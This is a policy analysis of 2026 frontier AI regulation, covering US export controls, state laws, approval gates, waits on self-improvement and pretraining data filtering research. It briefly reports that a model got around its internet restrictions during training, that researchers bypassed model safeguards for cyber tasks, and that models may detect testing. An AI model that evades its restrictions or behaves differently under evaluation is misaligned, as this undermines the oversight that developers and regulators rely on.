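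Federal policy has changed little since October. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to coordinate the department's enforcement of existing laws, for instance against people who misuse AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act was still reworking the bill at the end of November. A separate bill that would require government review had only reached committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

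### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could export or transfer Mythos and Fable, two of its most capable models, or give any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the restriction on access covered foreign citizens employed by Anthropic inside the United States. Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

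The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. People could use this workaround to get the models to perform cyber tasks that Anthropic meant to restrict, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

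On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Commerce uses such "is-informed" letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world from an AI model.

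Mayer Brown identifies several weak points in the legal case. Commerce treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, to justify restricting foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

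These objections are serious, and a court might well reject a similar order. But a company would still have to obey it or risk penalties while the case went on. In practice, the US government can therefore block a release for a while, though its legal authority to do so is uncertain.

This power also affects the voluntary arrangements. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request. OpenAI was free to refuse, but the government had just forced a competitor to take its models offline, which must have made refusal look risky.

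The government did not publish the letter, and when the controls ended, it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. Other developers therefore could not learn which capabilities would lead to an order or what conditions they would have to meet to restart. The secrecy also added to suspicion that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security recommends that Commerce publish guidance on the threat and on the steps needed to remove it.

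Commerce might have a stronger legal basis for acting on dangerous biological capabilities. Just Security explains that the Export Control Reform Act lets the department require a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that can help people make a biological weapon fits that provision more directly than one that finds software flaws, though the dispute over remote access would remain.

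The controls applied to access and transfers, so they did not require training to stop. A similar letter about an unfinished model could still interrupt its training if foreign employees needed access to the checkpoints.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53's strictest rules apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above \$500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework with capability thresholds. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the law also forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risks from their models. A company may be able to keep quiet about a dangerous result for a time, but it can't publicly deny it.

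Unlike the rules on incidents, two parts of SB 53 can require a developer to disclose a test result. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that when a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing. The legislative text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* provides for a confidential channel for sending these summaries.

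This is the clearest legal duty in this comparison to tell a government about a model that only the developer's staff use. But the state receives only a summary of the results and has no power to restrict the model in response.

The state attorney general can seek up to \$1 million for each violation, such as a company breaking its own framework. By the earlier estimate, idling 100,000 accelerators costs \$6 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals the cost of about four hours of a halt. A company could face penalties for several violations, and bad publicity might hurt more than the money, but the fine alone gives a developer little reason to keep an expensive promise.

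California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. California's SB 813, as first written in 2025, relied on incentives instead. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified models, and developers that chose certification would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. The bill would not have forced developers to act on a dangerous result.

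New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it sets a deadline for reporting incidents, but the deadline is 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's disclosure rules.

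Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. CSIS reports that the law requires third-party evaluation, whereas legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements before their bills became law. Third-party evaluation would help with the problem of companies judging their own tests, but an evaluator's finding does not by itself stop a release.

### China and the United Kingdom

China already has a kind of approval requirement for public AI services. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The assessment focuses on prohibited content, so it may reveal little about biological or cyber capabilities. The measures do not apply to companies that develop and use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China,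 so they do not cover most training and internal deployment. Chinese officials also have considerable informal power over companies and could probably stop a project without a specific law.

The United Kingdom has no law specific to frontier models. AISI works with developers by agreement. It can report a dangerous result to the developer and to ministers, but it can't order the developer to stop training or delay a release.

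### A biology finding in the middle of a run

Suppose a large US company that sells its models in Europe started a 90-day pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2026. At a steady speed, the run passed the EU threshold after

$$90 \times \frac{10^{25}}{3 \times 10^{26}} = 3 \text{ days}$$

and the Californian one after 30 days. The company knew the size of the run in advance, so it has already notified the European Commission. On day 45, in early December, a checkpoint crosses the company's own biology threshold. Tests suggest that the model could significantly help people with basic training to make a known biological weapon.

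The company probably doesn't have to tell any government that day. No harm has occurred, so there is no incident to report in California or Europe, and New York's law is not yet in force. The notice to the Commission concerned only computing power. The June order offers voluntary review for cyber capabilities, so it has no procedure for this result. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, it can share the finding there. A safety team member who believes the company is hiding a specific and substantial danger to the public can report it to the state attorney general, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation.

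Whether the company must stop depends mostly on what it has promised. If it signed the EU Code, it may continue development only if it judges the risk acceptable. It could argue that the checkpoint is stored on isolated machines, that very few staff can use it, and that it will add filters before release. That argument is stronger for biology than for cyber, because the model can't do the laboratory work. If the weights are poorly protected, the argument fails, and the company should halt until it has secured them.

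In California, the company must halt if its published framework requires a halt. Neither Anthropic's voluntary policy nor OpenAI's would require one for this result. Both companies keep separate documents for their legal duties, so the attorney general might not be able to enforce everything in the voluntary policies.

A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish the change within 30 days. If the company on day 50 dropped a promise to halt, it could wait until day 80 to publish the new text, ten days before the run ends. The attorney general could still ask whether the company had broken the old version between day 45 and day 50.

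Suppose the company carries on and lets its researchers use the checkpoint to write code. It assesses the catastrophic risk of this internal use on day 46, one day after sending its latest quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The next summary is due around day 135, about six weeks after pretraining finishes. The company can report sooner, but the law does not require it to.

If the company releases the model, it must disclose the finding in the transparency report it publishes in California and, as a signatory of the Code, in the Model Report it gives the AI Office. If the AI Office thinks the filters are too weak, it can evaluate the model, demand better safeguards and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn from the European market. The company could avoid this by releasing the model only in the United States, where the remaining legal obstacle would be that the Commerce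 Department might send another letter.

If somebody steals the checkpoint on day 60, a company that has signed the Code must report the theft within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, though it could dispute whether that rule applies to a model it has not yet released. Under the incident rules in California's SB 53, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Until then, those rules would not require the company to report the theft, even though the model can help make biological weapons.

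## Should a government have to approve further training or release?

An approval gate is a point in training or release that a developer may not pass without government permission. US and European law has no such gate for frontier models, though authorities there can restrict some models after release or control their export. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the government to have the power to block releases, and five months later called for it to have power over training as well. OpenAI's proposals would give the government less control.

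### Where a gate could stand

| Gate | What the agency can examine | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large run | The plan, the company's security, tests of earlier models | Training a model that the company can't protect or contain | Harm from a capability that nobody forecast |
| During the run | Checkpoints | Further growth of a dangerous capability | Theft of checkpoints that already exist |
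| Before internal deployment | A nearly finished model and the monitoring of staff use | Damage by AI agents at work inside the company, use of the model to build its successor | Accidents during training, theft of the weights |
| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse by customers, publication of dangerous weights | Theft of the weights, anything that happens inside the company |

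Requiring approval before release does not prevent theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training produces them. It also could not have prevented OpenAI's September incident, in which a model got around its internet restrictions during training. Combined with strong security, it addresses most of the danger that a model will help people make biological weapons, but the dangers from cyber skills and automated research can begin before release.

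The earlier a government agency has to decide on approval, the less evidence it has about what a model can do. Before a training run, it can only forecast the model's capabilities. It can judge the developer's security much better at that point, for instance by hiring professionals to try to steal the previous model's weights. Requiring approval before training is therefore more practical as a check on security than on capability.

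If a 90-day run continues during a 14-day review, the agency's verdict will apply to a model that has since trained for another 16% of the run. Pausing the run avoids this, but at the earlier price, 100,000 idle chips cost \$84 million over 14 days, and three such reviews would cost \$252 million. It would be cheaper to pause a run only when a checkpoint crosses a threshold.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

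OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority for projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below that threshold would need no licence. The post also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

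Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues called for safety standards for frontier models and a duty on developers to register and report their work. Their options for enforcing the standards included requiring a national licence to deploy a model, and perhaps to develop one. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate.

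California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let developers judge a model's risk themselves instead of requiring a licence. It would have forbidden them to release a model, or use it for purposes beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. This approach needs no expert agency to approve each model, but a lawsuit may come too late to stop a release.

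In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay at least \$1 million a day. Taking part is a weaker condition for release than passing. The minimum fine is also small for a large company, since one with revenue of \$20 billion a year takes in about \$55 million a day.

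### OpenAI's test without a veto

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would require CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

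Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If developers submit 15 models a year and the agency can finish only 10 reviews on time, the other five reach the public without a completed government test. If the law instead held every model back until the agency had finished, the same staff shortage would delay five models, however safe they were. Legislators could combine the two rules by allowing release after a missed deadline only if the model's early test scores were well below the warning levels.

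Even a completed evaluation would have only indirect force. Khan thinks liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences, but the blueprint covers liability in a single principle.

The blueprint would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan worries that Congress could cancel those laws long before CAISI has the tests and standards to run a federal system. California would then lose rules that already work, such as SB 53's requirement to report on internal use, before anything replaced them.

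### Anthropic's menu of powers

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and either earn more than \$500 million a year from AI or spend more than \$1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would regularly examine the models and publish a review of the developer's risk report.

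Under one approach in the framework, a government agency could act if

- the developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from models as deployed, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use, but none of these remedies would stop a training run.

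In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei compares this with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. Anthropic's framework is looser than FAA certification, which a new type of aircraft must have before an airline can carry passengers in it. The framework requires regular evaluation but doesn't clearly require one before each release, so the government might act only after a dangerous model was in use.

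Anthropic also offers several ways to limit the agency. One is to make it sue for every remedy, with temporary measures available when a catastrophe is imminent. Another is to let it act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. The second option protects companies from arbitrary officials, but if a classified government test found a biological capability that a competent evaluator had missed, the agency would know about the danger and be unable to act. Allowing it to ask a court for a short temporary order based on its own evidence would fix this.

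### Power over training

In November Amodei extended his proposals to cover what happens inside the company. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants authorities to be able to stop a model's release, training or internal use, under clear procedures, when it poses an unacceptable risk to society. Developers would have to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.

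Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds and calls the plan "an early outline".

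In June he had written that AI might one day be less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that people could turn into weapons, and that tougher rules might then be necessary. Governments certify an aircraft before it goes into service, but they control who may possess nuclear material at all. If merely having a certain model is dangerous, requiring approval only before its release would be too late.

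On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out a proposal for OpenAI. Besides the shared capability thresholds already described, they want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise over time. They don't name a number, a law or a regulator to enforce the limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the limits "a high-level idea" and reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, the measure it favours for setting thresholds. Those figures could help a regulator choose a threshold.

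| Proposal | Where the gate would stand | Can a public authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No approval gate, but a ban on unreasonably risky use or release | Only by going to court |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Release | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part in testing |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Release | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Further releases after a violation | Yes, possibly only through a court |
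| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Each capability threshold | Not specified |

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. According to Reuters, Amodei says current models can't do this but may be able to soon.

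If capability doubles every four months, or about 120 days, the wait lasts half to three quarters of one doubling. In that time capability grows by a factor of

$$2^{60/120} \approx 1.4 \quad \text{to} \quad 2^{90/120} \approx 1.7$$

The wait would not delay progress much, because researchers could keep using older models. In the earlier example, where a new model made research 30% faster, a 90-day wait set research back by only about 21 days.

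The wait would have a much larger effect if each generation of AI had to build the next. A 90-day wait would then allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, even if training took no time at all. If each generation were twice as capable as the one before, capability could grow in a year by a factor of

$$2^4 = 16 \quad \text{or} \quad 2^6 = 64$$

With a doubling every four months, the factor is $2^3 = 8$ a year. Limiting progress to that rate would take a wait of about 120 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could still allow faster progress. But even a 60-day wait would rule out a long chain of self-improvements within a few weeks and give people time to study each model before it built another.

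This calculation assumes that every generation brings the same gain. The wait limits how many steps a developer can take but not how large they are, so one large step could still be dangerous. A developer might also avoid the wait with a series of small improvements, none of which makes a model "much more capable" than the last. To prevent that, the law could compare each new model with the last one that completed the wait.

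The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that under Anthropic's 14-day rule the company decides which work counts as safety. A tool that finds errors in training, for example, can make a model both safer and more capable. Enforcing a wait required by law would take inspectors who can see how the company uses its models and computing power.

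### What other regulators can measure

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) contrasts AI with mature industries such as nuclear power, where regular and extensive risk assessments are common. Regulators in those industries can measure things that have no good equivalent in AI.

| Industry | What the regulator can measure | Nearest equivalent for AI |
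|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Whether a wing holds at 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service | Attacks on the safeguards, with no known greatest load |
| Medicines | Benefits and side effects in randomised trials of patients | Trials with novices, which take longer than many release cycles |
| Nuclear power | Failure rates of parts, combined into an estimate of the chance of core damage | A safety case with few reliable failure rates |

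Engineers know roughly what forces a wing will meet, but an AI agency doesn't know how hard people will try to misuse a model or what tools they will have a year later. A model may also detect that someone is testing it. Khan adds that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement, and that even tests for cyber and biological capability lack agreed standards.

An agency that relied on weak tests to approve models would make many mistakes. The earlier test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, an agency using that test would, on average, stop 3 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and approve the other 2 dangerous models. That may be acceptable if a refusal leads to a month of further tests and better safeguards, but it would be hard to defend if a refusal were permanent. Approving the 2 dangerous models could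 also give customers false confidence in them.

The agency could do better by judging the safeguards. It can already have experts attack the filters, try to steal the weights and plant misbehaviour to see whether the monitors catch it. These tests don't prove that a model is safe either, but they measure safeguards, which the developer can repair.

Government approval could also be slow, as it is in medicine. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. With a doubling every four months, seven years is 21 doublings. Nobody quoted here proposes an approval process nearly that long for AI, but when a White House official cited the Food and Drug Administration as a parallel in May, Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #167* called it "the actual worst option" unless the goal was to strangle or pause American AI without China doing the same.

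### Who would judge the models?

An agency might not need many people. Khan counts roughly five frontier companies. Suppose, for illustration, that each develops three frontier models a year and that a release review takes ten specialists four weeks. The 15 reviews would then take 600 person-weeks, or about 13 people working full time. Reviews of the same size at all four gates would take about 52 people. Hiring people with the right skills would be harder, because the companies also want them and can usually pay more.

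Governments have some expertise, including classified intelligence and knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons. Khan suggests that, with so few companies to assess, a government body could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. But it would need access to models and methods that only the companies have now, and its officials would need security clearances and agreements to share secret information.

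A regulator that depends on the companies risks capture, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measurements with the firms it measures. Khan warns that an agency which keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. Public consultation on changes to the standards would help. Anthropic proposes to pay evaluators from a common fund and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one.

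Start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker, also worries that such rules favour established companies, which can afford "armies of lawyers". Khan agrees that audits and evaluations could impose costs on a start-up just as it reaches the frontier, depending on the threshold and on who pays.

Anthropic's limits on revenue and spending would partly protect small companies. A start-up that earns \$50 million and spends \$400 million on research would be exempt even if it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But its model could be as dangerous as one from a larger company. Public funding for the tests would protect small companies without exempting their most capable models.

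### Political control

Recent US government actions show the danger of political misuse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing on 10 June. Two days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline, with no published standard for restoring them. The White House had already vetoed wider access to Mythos in the spring, according to Mowshowitz, who thought such vetoes were probably illegal but doubted this would stop the administration.

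Supporters of required approval can reply that the government already blocks models, so a law with written criteria would at least restrain it. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency would have to apply the same standards to all models of equivalent capability, and a developer could get a fast court review. This argument holds only if the law also restricts the government's ability to block models informally. Otherwise, an official who loses under the new procedure could send another export-control letter.

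Authority over training would give a government more power than authority over release. An official who can hold up a training run can press a company to change a model before the public has seen it, including for reasons unrelated to safety. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Limiting the agency to a short list of risks and requiring written reasons for its decisions would reduce the danger, though reasons that described how to build a weapon would have to stay secret.

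### Delay and foreign competition

A delay in approval can keep a new treatment from patients or a better tool for finding software flaws from defenders. Amodei acknowledges this problem outside AI regulation, and worries more that regulators will slow down AI-assisted medicine than that they will miss its risks. A critic could fairly ask why a new AI agency would avoid the problems he sees in drug regulation. He answers that AI creates unfamiliar dangers that can emerge very quickly, whereas drug regulators apply rules designed for a slower and less reliable way of developing medicines. That explains why AI may need government approval, but it doesn't guarantee that the approval process will be fast.

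The effect on competition depends on whether the next model has to wait too. Suppose a company builds a new generation every 120 days. If a release review takes 30 days, each product arrives 30 days late, but the company can train the next one in the meantime, so its pace stays the same. If it must wait 30 days before starting each training run, the cycle grows to 150 days and progress slows by

$$1 - \frac{120}{150} = 20\%$$

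A foreign rival that kept its pace would gain about 2.4 months a year and close a six-month gap in two and a half years. An agency could avoid much of this lost time by reviewing the plan and the company's security before the previous training run ends.

Amodei wants limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, in addition to the chip export controls he called for in September. Mowshowitz thinks that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to slow China down. Both replies are more convincing for a review that takes weeks than for one that takes years. The lead could also shrink for other reasons, so an agency should be able to shorten its reviews as well as extend them.

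### Open weights and thresholds that age

An agency should be strictest about published weights, since nobody can recall them, and should test what a skilled attacker could do with them. But if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model, a national approval requirement can't keep it from anyone determined to download it, and may only delay the danger. Anthropic's framework therefore also calls for investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, and such defences help wherever the capability comes from.

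A fixed computing threshold will also miss more models over time. At the rate of efficiency gains in the earlier examples, in two years a developer could use a ninth of the computing power to match a model trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP.

Anthropic expects this problem and wants the agency to review its criteria every year, and perhaps to adopt a capability threshold later. Lowering the computing threshold to keep up would cover many harmless models. Computing power is still useful for deciding which models to test first, but the test result should decide which ones need approval. Capability tests also become outdated as models come to pass them all, so the agency needs the authority to replace them without waiting for a new law.

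### The companies' interests and the case against a gate

The companies behind these proposals would gain from some of them. Replacing several state laws with federal law would simplify compliance for OpenAI, and an evaluator without a veto would constrain it little. Khan also finds it convenient that the blueprint defines safety as preventing catastrophes. This definition leaves out privacy, fraud and lost jobs, which impose more continuous costs on a business. Mowshowitz points out that the major companies already test their models before release and use outside testers, so a law requiring testing might change little for them.

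Amodei published his November essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the blog Tech Trenches regards it as a repeat of warnings and calls for regulation that its author has heard since 2019. The timing doesn't show that the proposals are wrong, and parts of them would also hurt Anthropic. A 90-day wait would do more harm to a company that relies heavily on its own models for research. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to shield companies from stricter state rules. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes him as saying that such a law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

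The best argument against requiring government approval is that an agency may be unable to recognise a dangerous model, even if the risks are real. This argument doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Amodei's June essay sets out two of its premises. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. It is also hard to foresee what a technology will do until it is difficult to control, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei gives these as reasons why early AI laws might have missed the real dangers, but he says the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

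Karnofsky thought in 2024 that research alone might take decades to produce mature risk management, and that companies should try out imperfect practices and revise them often. Requiring government approval could make those practices hard to change too early. Companies might then write whatever they thought the approving agency expected to read. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has already written one framework for California's law and another that it actually uses. On this view, the government should require strong security and honest disclosure, hold developers liable for harm, and let them decide whether to train and release their models.

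Liability is the weakest part of that alternative when the possible harm is very large. A company with assets of \$200 billion could pay for only a fifth of a \$1 trillion disaster, so even if it were certain to be sued, it would not bear the full cost of a reckless release. Insurance could cover more, but insurers would need the same measurements that the agency lacks. The opponents have a stronger case against requiring approval before training, when an agency would often have to refuse permission based on a forecast, than after a finished model has failed a test and its developer wants to publish the weights. By then the evidence is as good as it will get before anyone is hurt, and publication can't be reversed.

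## What should be reported about how the model was trained, and to whom?

An evaluation shows what one model can do. Someone who also knows how the developer trained the model can look for the cause and judge whether other models are likely to have the same capability. But a detailed enough description of the training could help someone build the capability on purpose, so regulators, other developers and the public should get different amounts of detail.

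### What a report could contain

| Item | Does it help explain the capability? | Does it help predict it in other models? | Could it help someone reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Yes, if the capability depends on specialised texts | Yes, others can check whether they use the same sources | Little for broad categories, much more for a list of documents |
| Data filters | Yes, they show what the developer tried to leave out | Yes, if the developer measured how much the filters missed | Yes, if the report includes the removed documents |
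| Computing power | Little by itself | Roughly, by identifying models of similar size | Little |
| Training stages | Yes, together with test scores from each stage | Yes, others know when to test | Somewhat |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Yes, if the model practised the skill or something close to it | Yes, for developers with similar tasks | Yes, if the report includes the tasks and the programs that grade them |
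| Checkpoint where the capability appeared | Yes, it narrows down the cause | Yes | Little |

Scores from a few checkpoints take little effort to report and reveal little sensitive information. Suppose a model scores 20% on a cyber test after pretraining, 24% after supervised fine-tuning and 61% after reinforcement learning. Other developers can then learn that they should test after reinforcement learning, without seeing any of the tasks. A breakdown by stage is much less useful if the score rises steadily throughout training.

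A regulator may want to repeat part of the training on a small model to check the developer's explanation, but hardly anyone else has a good reason to reproduce a dangerous capability.

### Does removing the data remove the capability?

If a model gets a dangerous capability from specialised texts, a model trained without those texts should lack it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, one with the full data and the others with filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A lighter version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last part of training and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power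 as training.

The researchers then asked the models about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the standard multiple-choice questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer got 46% right. So they removed those questions and also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

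The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The removed documents were clearly the main source of the knowledge for these models, so a report on the data would have explained a good deal about what they could do.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, where a search tool could put it. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do with internet access. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to plan and carry out a project. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents but not for tendencies such as writing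 toxic text, which require no special knowledge.

The fine-tuning was also small, using 300 million tokens, or about 0.06% of the number used in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with a suitable set of texts could reverse the filter for less than \$100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be harder to obtain than the computing. The dataset and tests they relied on had cost more than \$200,000 to make. As a precaution, they did not release the documents their filter had removed, which would have given an attacker much of the text needed.

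### What later filtering studies add

Removing whole documents can leave behind fragments that a model can still learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from occasional quotations in its English training documents. A report listing "English web pages" as the data source would have been accurate but would not have explained how the model learned French.

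Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with the size of the model.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. They also developed an alternative in which separate parts of the network learn virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. The developer can switch these parts off for most users and leave them on for trusted ones. A report would then have to cover each version of the model, because one training run produces several sets of capabilities.

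Roland and colleagues also tested filtering when a developer can't identify all the relevant data. With only half the data labelled, filtering achieved little. The filtered models predicted text on the subjects the filter was meant to exclude as well as the unfiltered model had 85% of the way through its training. A report that mentions a filter should therefore include an estimate of how much relevant data the filter missed.

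Maiwald and colleagues studied models that work with protein sequences instead of language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The largest models lost the most ability on viral proteins but kept their ability on other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about \$80 of computing, even in the largest model, so anyone who can get the sequences can undo this filter.

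A developer may be able to make a removed capability harder to restore by training the model to predict the unwanted text badly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated this training with ordinary pretraining on filtered data. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to restore performance as when the developer had only filtered the data.

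All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. The trend with size is encouraging, but none of these studies tested whether it continues at the frontier. Most of the results also measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for what it can help someone do.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much they removed or how they measured success. These details would be a good minimum for a report, and a developer can give them without handing over any of the documents.

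### When the capability comes from general skill

Data filtering looks less promising for limiting cyber capability. A model trained to read, write, run and debug programs learns much of what it needs to find a security flaw, even if its training data includes no papers on how to break into computers.

In their experiment, Roland and colleagues treated cybersecurity papers as a separate subject but kept most ordinary code in the general data. Without the cybersecurity part, their model became worse at predicting such papers, but they did not test whether it could still find or exploit a flaw in a program. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

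If general skill causes the dangerous capability, a long list of data sources explains little, because most developers train on similar code. Reporting how the dangerous capability rises with ordinary skill is more useful. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a coding test, and 10%, 25% and 45% on a cyber test. A developer whose new model scores 75% on the coding test should expect about 35% on the cyber test. A forecast based on three models is uncertain, but other developers can use it to decide when to run the expensive tests, and it gives an attacker almost no help.

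Reinforcement-learning tasks may explain more of a dangerous capability than the pretraining data does. A developer that rewarded a model for getting programs to pass tests may also have rewarded persistence and searching for loopholes. Reporting the kinds of task, their number and the computing power used on them would let other developers check whether their own training is similar.

A model's ability in biology draws on both specific knowledge and general reasoning. Knowing the properties of a particular virus depends on having read about it, while working out why an experiment failed also takes general reasoning. A developer should therefore test its explanation for a dangerous capability before reporting it as the cause.

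### Tracing a capability to particular examples

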